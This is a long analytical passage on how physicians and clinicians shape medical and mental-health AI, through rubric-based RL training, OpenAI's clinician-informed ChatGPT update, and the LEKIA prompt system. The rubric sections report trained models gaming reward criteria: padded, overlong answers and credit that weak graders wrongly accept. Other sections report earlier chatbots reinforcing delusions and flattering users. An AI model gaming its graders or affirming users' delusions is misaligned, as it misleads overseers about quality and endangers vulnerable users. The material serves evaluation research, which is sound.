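In all, 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the work, at a cost of $15,173. That is cheap, at about $2.16 per question, but the physicians spent an average of only 5.4 minutes per question on three comparisons, a review and a check. With about a minute for each task, a physician could spot an obviously wrong criterion but would have little time to look up a dose.

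To cover more questions, the researchers grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles. For example, if a problem needs a physical examination, the answer should admit that limit, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more. The researchers sorted the principles by urgency, how much information is missing, whether the user is a professional, and 21 types of task. For each of 16,872 further questions, GPT-5.1 looked up the principles that applied (about 23 on average) and turned them into a rubric, which no physician checked individually.

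The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with GRPO, using a larger Qwen3 model as the grader. They tested the effect of each step on a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Rubrics used to train the 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
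| Rubrics from the principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.1's drafts raised scores by 16.0 points, and the physicians' edits added only 1.7. On the full benchmark, the drafts raised scores by 6.3 points and the edits added another 4.1. But on the safety and ethics questions of another test, LLMEval-Med, the unedited drafts did better than the edited ones. The table has no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

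This comparison probably understates what the physicians contributed. GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred before it drafted the rubrics, so even the drafts contain some expert judgement. Measuring the physicians' full contribution would also require training a model on rubrics drafted without their choices.

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard after training on the full set of rubrics. It scored higher than o3 (31.6%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%), all released in 2025, but lower than Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size. Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of drafts and edits on the larger model, so their results don't show how much of its 18.4-point gain came from physicians.

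The improvement extended beyond medicine. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult everyday requests, the larger model's score on the hard prompts rose from 33.9 to 74.6. This suggests that the model learned more than a medical checklist, although another language model judged these answers too. The researchers say that training made answers more helpful and safer but did little to improve multi-step reasoning.

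### Rubrics written by experts and by machines

In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric directly. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
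| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The machine-written rubrics matched the physicians' when the model had a good answer to work from, and in HealthBench physicians wrote those answers too. A model can apparently turn an expert's answer into criteria about as well as physicians can write criteria themselves, but it did worse without any expert material. Training a model to imitate the experts' answers gave the worst results, though a test scored by rubrics favours training on rubrics.

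Gunjal and colleagues also left out the machine-written "pitfalls", which describe mistakes to avoid, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfalls takes human intuition about which errors are common or dangerous. If so, experts' time may be better used writing penalties for such errors than listing what an answer should include.

Newer automatic methods produce better rubrics, but these still rank answers quite differently from physicians' rubrics. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then adds criteria for faults it finds in test answers, and the method removes any criterion that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. The researchers used the finished rubrics to rank eight models' answers to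 each of 1,704 HealthBench questions, then compared each ranking with the one from the physicians' rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.388, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The other automatic methods scored between 0.119 and 0.365.

This way of choosing criteria is risky in medicine because if the stronger model has a fault that the weaker one lacks, such as burying urgent advice in a long answer, the method may delete the criterion that would catch it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the rubrics, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time. Training on their rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 20.5% relative to its starting point, but they did not train a comparison model on the physicians' rubrics.

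Low agreement with physicians' rubrics is less damning if the rubrics themselves are faulty. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for faults in HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. A majority of five model judges labeled 55.9% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 11.3% bundled several requirements together. But the judges disagreed widely about which criteria were faulty, so these percentages are rough at best.

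Dixit and Hosseini ran a more rigorous test of the effect of bundling several items into one criterion. Some criteria give full points for "at least one of the following", so an answer that does one of four useful things earns as much as one that does all four. When they split such criteria into separate items and graded the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. The difference could matter more in training, since a model learns from whatever earns points.

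### When scores rise and answers get worse

Adding up points lets a model make up for a serious omission with easy extras. Suppose the psychiatrist adds ten criteria worth 2 points each to the lithium rubric, for general tips such as drinking enough water. An answer that asks about sleep and gives all ten tips but never mentions the prescriber scores 25 out of 35, or 71%. A short answer that asks about sleep and urges her to call her prescriber scores 15 out of 35, or 43%.

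Models can learn to exploit scoring criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and testing it with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. It responded to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text.

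The researchers could predict this problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting the key recommendation was too small to distinguish from noise.

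To remedy this, they grouped the criteria into two to five stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns the points for a stage only if it meets every criterion in that stage and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this change, the consensus score after training was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on individual criteria rose to 35.0. The trained model still did far worse on the consensus criteria than the untrained one. A language model did all the grading, so clinicians might find a larger or smaller decline.

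Mahmoud and colleagues attribute more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. In the machine-written rubrics they studied, 90.2% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding something. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics were somewhat more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. After a model was trained with a good grader, three leading models compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

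Both explanations are probably partly true. In the Qwen3 experiment, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost consensus score, so how the points are added up clearly matters. But grouping can't penalise a false statement that no criterion mentions.

### Misreadings by the grader

Rubric scores also depend on the model that applies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared grading models with the majority verdict of three leading models. On medical criteria, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92.1% of the time. Another small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed only 61.9% of the time, mostly because it gave credit too easily.

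Training makes such errors more common, because the model being trained increasingly gives answers that the grader wrongly accepts. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its highest HealthBench score partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain.

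The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the lithium case can illustrate:

- The grader accepts part of a requirement. The criterion calls for urging her to contact her prescriber and explaining why, and the answer gives no explanation.
- It assumes something the answer never states. The answer tells her to "take care of this soon", and the grader takes that to mean calling the prescriber.
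- It settles for the right topic. The criterion requires a question about how much she sleeps, and the answer offers general tips for sleeping well.

Experts can prevent some of these errors by putting one requirement in each criterion and describing exactly what the answer must contain. But better wording is unlikely to eliminate them, because both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, and the weaker one made about seven times as many.

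These findings also weaken the comparison between physician-written and machine-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them, so their results may include credit that a stronger grader would not have given. The 1.1-point difference between the two kinds of rubric is too small to show which is better.

### Errors that no criterion covers

Even a grader that applies the criteria perfectly will check only what they cover. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in each of many otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

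The most common result was a tie between the original and damaged versions of an answer. With ties counted as half, HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional, with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did barely better than guessing. Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. A physician writing a rubric cannot list every wrong number an answer might contain, though they can foresee that it might miss an emergency.

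Farrow and colleagues then had a model look up each claim with a search engine, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The model flagged roughly 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those were real errors or false alarms. Such a tool could show a clinician where to look, but at that rate the clinician would be checking more than half of the answers.

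### Training and testing on similar criteria

A model can also score well because its training resembled the test. Lyu and colleagues saw an extreme case in a preliminary experiment. They had GPT-5.1 answer 3,000 HealthBench questions with access to the rubrics, then fine-tuned a small model on those answers. The small model's score on the same questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but the model made no lasting progress on 2,000 other HealthBench questions.

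Keeping some questions back for testing, as Gunjal and colleagues did, prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward, because the same group wrote the criteria for both the training and test questions. Lyu and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by training on questions from elsewhere, with criteria from different physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions but had two other graders rescore the final answers, and their method still outperformed its rival. That makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one grader's weaknesses, but all the graders applied the same physicians' criteria.

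## How clinicians helped change ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

In 2025 more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT replies to people who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, or who are very attached to the chatbot. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company, alleging that an earlier version of ChatGPT helped him plan suicidal acts, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. OpenAI released the new version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), replies that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

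### From defining the harm to retraining the model

OpenAI describes a five-step process: define the harm, measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, retrain the model and change the product, then measure again.

OpenAI defined three areas of concern: severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Among severe symptoms, it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and very intense. It reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. OpenAI chose this focus before the clinicians it consulted confirmed it.

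Measuring the harm was difficult because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

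Only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It would find 90 real cases in a million messages and raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. It therefore also tests models before release on conversations it selected as likely to provoke bad replies.

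Outside mental health and safety experts then reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies, and engineers retrained the model. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the company moved the conversations because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

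### What a behaviour guide contains

OpenAI's behaviour guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of each kind of sensitive conversation, along with wanted and unwanted replies. The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Telling the two apart takes judgement, since a lonely person who chats every evening might fit either description.

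OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The spec now states more explicitly that a model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk.

The announcement includes two example replies but not the guides. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise and suggests people he could talk to. This is much better than agreeing with him. But the belief that outsiders insert thoughts is a classic symptom of psychosis. The reply attributes it to stress and suggests a doctor only "if these thoughts keep scaring you". Some psychiatrists would probably want a firmer push towards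 urgent care.

The other user would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. It also says it can be there "anytime" and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A clinician worried about dependence might mark the reply down for this.

### The clinicians' four tasks

The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI had already worked with this network on HealthBench. For the October update, psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners each did one or more of four tasks:

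- They wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts.
- They analysed the model's answers from a clinical point of view.
- They rated the safety of answers from different models.
- They gave general guidance and feedback on OpenAI's approach.

Engineers could train a model to imitate the ideal answers and use the ratings as preference data or to test finished models. OpenAI does not say how many clinicians did each task, how many answers they wrote or how engineers used those answers in training. The 170 clinicians could include people who wrote many answers and others who commented once on a policy.

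OpenAI says it wanted people with clinical experience, and from many countries so that its research would represent global views. It says detailed guides help it teach the model and track the model's behaviour before and after release. It made the test conversations difficult because a test that models nearly always pass cannot show much improvement. These reasons are sensible, but a model taught and tested with the same guides can learn a mistake from them and get a high score for it.

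### Three kinds of result

OpenAI reported ratings by clinicians, automated test scores and estimates from live traffic:

| Type of conversation | Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliant answers, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Live traffic: estimated fall in substandard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
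| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most direct evidence that professionals found the new answers better. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. But OpenAI published only the relative reductions in undesired answers, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers, which OpenAI describes as fair. Those figures include agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only 0.42 to 0.54 even if the clinicians judged half of the answers undesirable.

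The automated tests show a much larger change. In the mental health test, non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reductions were 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that was more inclined to flatter users, so they should have found the larger reductions. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the clinicians may have objected to answers that OpenAI's guides allow.

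The choice of test cases also exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the tests around cases its existing models had not handled ideally, so the August version was likely to do badly. (A system card is a safety document that a developer publishes about a model.) A student who resits only the questions she got wrong will usually gain a few marks through luck alone. Luck may explain part of the rise from 27% to 92%, but hardly all of it.

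The two documents also describe the scores differently. In the announcement, 92% is the share of answers that comply with desired behaviour, but what appears to be the same score in the addendum is the share that avoid content forbidden by OpenAI's policies. An answer to the woman who stopped her lithium could avoid all forbidden content and still fail to ask how much she is sleeping. Scores on the addendum's two self-harm tests rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Neither pair matches the announcement's 77% and 91%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

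The live-traffic estimates come closest to what users experience, but they depend on identifying rare conversations accurately. The self-harm figure also covers a period when OpenAI introduced other safeguards alongside the new model. The new version was slightly less reliable on facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

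### Isolating the clinicians' contribution

The results make it likely that ChatGPT's replies improved, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from clinicians. The October model's gains over GPT-4o could come from anything OpenAI changed between the two generations. The comparison with August's GPT-5 is narrower, but it still combines the effects of new guides, new training data and any other changes the engineers made.

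OpenAI doesn't report results for a version trained without the clinicians' work. To measure their contribution, it could have trained two copies of GPT-5 by the same method and on the same amount of data, one with guides and example answers written by its own staff and the other with the clinicians' material. Clinicians who had worked on neither copy could then have rated the answers without knowing which model produced them. Without such a comparison, the 65% to 80% reduction can be attributed only to the project as a whole.

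### Later models and independent tests

Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has included tests for mental health and emotional reliance in its standard safety checks before release. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced tests with long simulated conversations, which may reveal problems that a single reply would not.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, reports a decline on these tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model the same day. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy. The company deliberately makes these conversations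 difficult, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported a more favourable result for long conversations about self-harm, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Newer models complied in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The 99% figure is hard to compare with the 90.1% from August without knowing which models and tests OpenAI used. The company warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change.

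Independent researchers have also found improvements. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, used a language model to play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each about conspiracies, delusions and similar subjects. Two research assistants rated the replies, taking into account the severity of each instance of bad behaviour, and found three times as much bad behaviour per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. Good behaviour, such as challenging the user or suggesting outside help, increased only slightly with GPT-5. The two assistants' ratings correlated only moderately (0.41 across individual behaviours). Because the study compared model generations, it cannot isolate the effect of the October update.

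Kirgis and colleagues also found that test results depended on how they accessed the model. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as in the app. When they tested the same API model two months apart, the results reversed. A test of "GPT-5" is therefore weak evidence about the October update unless the testers record the date and whether they used the app or the API. The same caution applies to the test eWeek describes, in which ChatGPT-5 did not at first challenge a character who spoke of purifying himself and his wife with fire.

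The largest independent test came from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from at least eight developers. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide, but would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, and Transluce published a template of its agreements with them.

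*DelusionEval* (2026) also found an improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with the rate of claims that the user or their ideas had some grand significance falling from 45.1% to 6.7%. However, the test conversations came from only 18 users, and GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour became more common when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

These tests strengthen the case that newer models are safer, but not that OpenAI's clinicians made them so, because other developers' models improved too. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Anthropic also credits "expert-informed training", so comparing developers does not isolate the effect of expert input.

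Much of the earlier testing also concentrated on emergencies. In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% of the test's 1,215 invented conversations are not acute, and that for each conversation two experts independently wrote scoring criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, which a third reviewed. It also reports that models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. OpenAI wrote the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so the scores are not independent evidence.

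Outside groups still find serious problems. On 8 October 2026, the child safety organisation Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In OpenAI's own tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm but only 80.8% for eating disorders, according to its system card.

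Product design can also make good advice less useful. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) reports that clinicians and suicide prevention organisations contributed to the design, and that a trained reviewer checks every alert. But someone in crisis may struggle to set up the feature, according to Chatterjee's *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (2026).

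### Who decides on a release

OpenAI asks outside experts for advice but makes the decisions itself. Besides the physician network, it has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members mostly study mental health, child development or how people use technology. OpenAI describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI, and states that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make" (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

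The council had little formal part in the October update. OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October, eleven days after the new model went live, but had consulted many of its members informally before then. They had helped decide which parental controls to build first and influenced the wording of messages to parents whose teenager might be in distress. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions* that the council had eight members at launch, but a later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six.

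A dispute over erotic conversations tested the council's influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced plans for an "adult mode" within hours of the council's launch. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". They also feared that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. OpenAI told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

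OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company told the *Financial Times* that it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The council got what it wanted, at least for the time being, but The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors. The council's warning may have influenced them, although it had not been enough to stop the plans in January.

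OpenAI can hold back a model when its leaders think the risk is too high. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns unrelated to this clinical work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). A month earlier, it had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the lower self-harm score. The company weighed the evidence and made both decisions itself.

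## Guidance in layers: principles, cases and repeated correction

OpenAI's clinicians gave advice, and the company decided what to do with it. In *LEKIA*, Zhao and Hu (2025) argue that a practitioner should instead be in charge of how the system behaves. Both work at New York University and describe themselves as experts in special education and psychology. They built LEKIA (Layered Expert Knowledge Injection Architecture) to give psychological support in special education.

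In layered guidance, experts contribute at several levels, usually principles, then cases, then corrections. LEKIA, one example, puts everything the expert writes into the prompt of a general-purpose model (Google's Gemini in the prototype) and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

### Principles, cases and learning notes

The principles draw on motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change, and on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Under these principles, the model should assign each message to one of four levels, from normal conversation to urgent intervention, and follow the guidance for replying at that level. At the urgent level, it should respond warmly, decline to act as a counsellor and refer the user to a qualified person.

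The next layer is 20 model cases. Each contains a user's message, the expert's reply and notes on the expert's reasoning, such as the level of intervention, the cause of the distress and whether the reply should include a referral. Ordinary demonstrations leave out this reasoning. To avoid using students' records, the experts started from anonymised posts in online mental health communities and rewrote them until nobody could trace the originals.

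For the corrections, Zhao and Hu deliberately chose another 20 cases that were harder and more ambiguous. The model answers them, the expert criticises the answers, and the system turns the criticism into "learning notes" that it adds to the prompt. Without such a record, a correction made in conversation is lost when the conversation ends. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a similar method, but the feedback comes from another model.

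In one early round, the model responded to sensitive disclosures with a robotic warning not to share names, addresses or phone numbers. The expert added a penalty for such warnings. The warnings stopped, but the replies became too short, so the expert added a reward for sympathetic, open-ended questions. According to Zhao and Hu, three or four rounds are usually enough. These penalties and rewards are lines of text that the model reads, unlike the numerical rewards in reinforcement learning.

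Notes can accumulate and contradict the principles, so a separate program checks for conflicts. Zhao and Hu planted a note that encouraged specific advice, which conflicts with a principle against offering solutions, and the program caught it. They report only this one planted conflict, and a program that checks for contradictions will miss a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the prompt.

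### One message through the layers

Suppose a user writes that they have left a suicide note, plan to die that night and are waiting for a roommate to fall asleep. Before the message reaches the model, a privacy filter replaces any names and other identifying details with placeholders. The model's prompt already contains the principles, cases and learning notes, which the system loads at the start of the session.

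With only the principles, the model correctly treated this message as urgent, but it gave several suitable crisis numbers, detailed instructions and a lot of reassurance, which is too much for someone in acute distress to take in. In Zhao and Hu's account, adding the model cases tends to make replies to suicidal users richer and more professional, but they still read like imitations of the examples. With the learning notes as well, the model thanked the user for having the courage to share this, said it had to ensure their safety, and gave clear safety instructions followed by a single contact. A final check scans the reply before the user sees it.

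The notes made a similar difference in less urgent conversations. One user felt "redundant" after seeing classmates' posts about jobs and travel. With only the principles, the model suggested a break from social media. The full system first asked whether the user was hurt more by the classmates' achievements or by feeling stuck while everyone else moved on. Zhao and Hu picked these examples to illustrate the improvement, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

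### Details the user never gave

The final check addresses a problem that the privacy filter can create. If a user writes "my father", the filter may replace it with "[Family Member 1]", and the model may then write "your father" because that phrase is likely in such a conversation. The model may also mention a father when the user has written only "my family". If the user's mother was the one who hurt them, the reply is wrong and may upset them. A correct guess reveals information that the filter was supposed to hide.

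The check blocks a reply that introduces a sensitive detail the user has not mentioned. Zhao and Hu tested it on a user who had been scolded by their family and felt unloved:

| Reply | What the user had said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationships can be complex and painful | Mentioned only "my family" | Passed |
| Your father's behaviour is inappropriate | Mentioned only "my family" | Blocked |
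| Your father's behaviour is inappropriate | Had said earlier that their father hit them | Passed |

Zhao and Hu claim "perfect precision" for the check. All three results are correct, but three are too few to rule out an error rate as high as about 60%. The three results also don't include harder cases, such as a user who writes "my stepdad" and gets a reply about their father.

### The 120-case test

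Zhao and Hu tested three versions of the system on 120 cases from the collection that had supplied the model cases and the hard cases, with no overlap between the sets:

| Measure | Principles only | With cases | With cases and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level of intervention | 94.2% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Fit with the expert's expectations, out of 35 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 32.1 |
| Quality of the reply, out of 25 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 21.4 |
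| Overall score, out of 100 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 90.2 |

The full system scored 11.6 points higher than the version with only principles, which scored 78.6 out of 100. Zhao and Hu describe this as a 14.8% improvement, which is a relative figure. Nearly all of the gain came from the two measures of how the model replied, which account for 60 of the 100 points. The score on the other 40 points stayed at about 37 in all three versions. With only the principles, the model chose the right level of intervention in 113 of the 120 cases, and the full system got just five more right.

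Adding the cases made no statistically significant difference (d = 0.075), but adding the corrections did (d = 0.279, p = 0.008). For the whole gain over principles alone, d was 0.338. This statistic, Cohen's d, expresses a difference in units of its usual variation. The published figures fit this version of the formula:

d = (average gain per case) / (standard deviation of the gains)

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A d of 0.338 implies that the gains had a standard deviation of about 34 points, so results varied widely from case to case. With 120 cases, the data are consistent with a true gain of about 5 to 18 points. For the model cases alone, they are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 9. The test therefore doesn't show that model cases are useless, or even that corrections help more than model cases do.

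A standard deviation of 34 points is also about what we would see if a case's scores were unrelated across versions. That is odd, because a difficult message should usually be difficult for every version. Much of the variation may be chance, either in the replies or in the scoring.

The design further limits the conclusions. Every version, including the baseline, contained the expert's principles, so the test cannot show how expert input compares with none. Zhao and Hu added corrections only on top of cases, so the test also cannot show what corrections would achieve without cases. They did not try adding the 20 hard cases as ordinary examples with the expert's answers, which would have shown whether the repeated correction mattered or only the additional material.

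The scoring also favours the corrected system, because replies earned points for matching the expert's expectations, such as being "warm yet firm" and avoiding lists of suggestions, and the corrections taught the model these same preferences. Two experts scored independently, with a kappa of 0.742, which is high for judgements of this kind. They then settled their differences by discussion, using AI tools to help keep the scoring consistent. Their agreement suggests that they could apply the standard reliably, but the standard is based on one expert's practice. Zhao and Hu acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they ran the evaluation in a controlled setting and still need to test the system in special education over a longer period. The results therefore don't show whether students would feel or cope better.

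### Should experts own the behaviour of such systems?

Zhao and Hu want experts to design the behaviour of such systems directly instead of labelling data for engineers. They argue that knowledge and values are inseparable in care. A teacher deciding how to answer a distressed student, for example, needs to know both what tends to help and what a professional ought to do. In their view, existing methods separate knowledge from values. Retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, supplies facts but little judgement. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can instil values, but they are slow and need technical skills that most practitioners lack, whereas an expert can change LEKIA's principles in minutes.

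Zhao and Hu also argue that practitioners foresee risks that engineers miss, and give the invented father as an example. This is a good reason to have practitioners review a system closely, but it doesn't show that they need to own it. An engineer who consulted the same expert might have built the same check. To test whether ownership matters, they would have to compare their system with one where engineers wrote the notes after interviewing the expert.

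Their boldest claim is that expert ownership makes the system safer, because the expert's skill caps its capabilities and the expert's ethics limit its behaviour. They concede that the system will also inherit gaps in the expert's knowledge. But a prompt doesn't remove any of the underlying model's capabilities, and models do not always follow instructions.

In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) had experienced counsellors create simulated patients for trainees to practise with. The counsellors praised, criticised or rewrote the simulated patients' replies, and a language model turned this feedback into written principles for the prompt, much as LEKIA produces its notes. In pilot tests, 55 of 276 replies (20%) failed to follow the principles satisfactorily or did not suit the conversation. For example, a simulated patient told to react hesitantly to encouragement might hesitate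 when nobody had offered encouragement.

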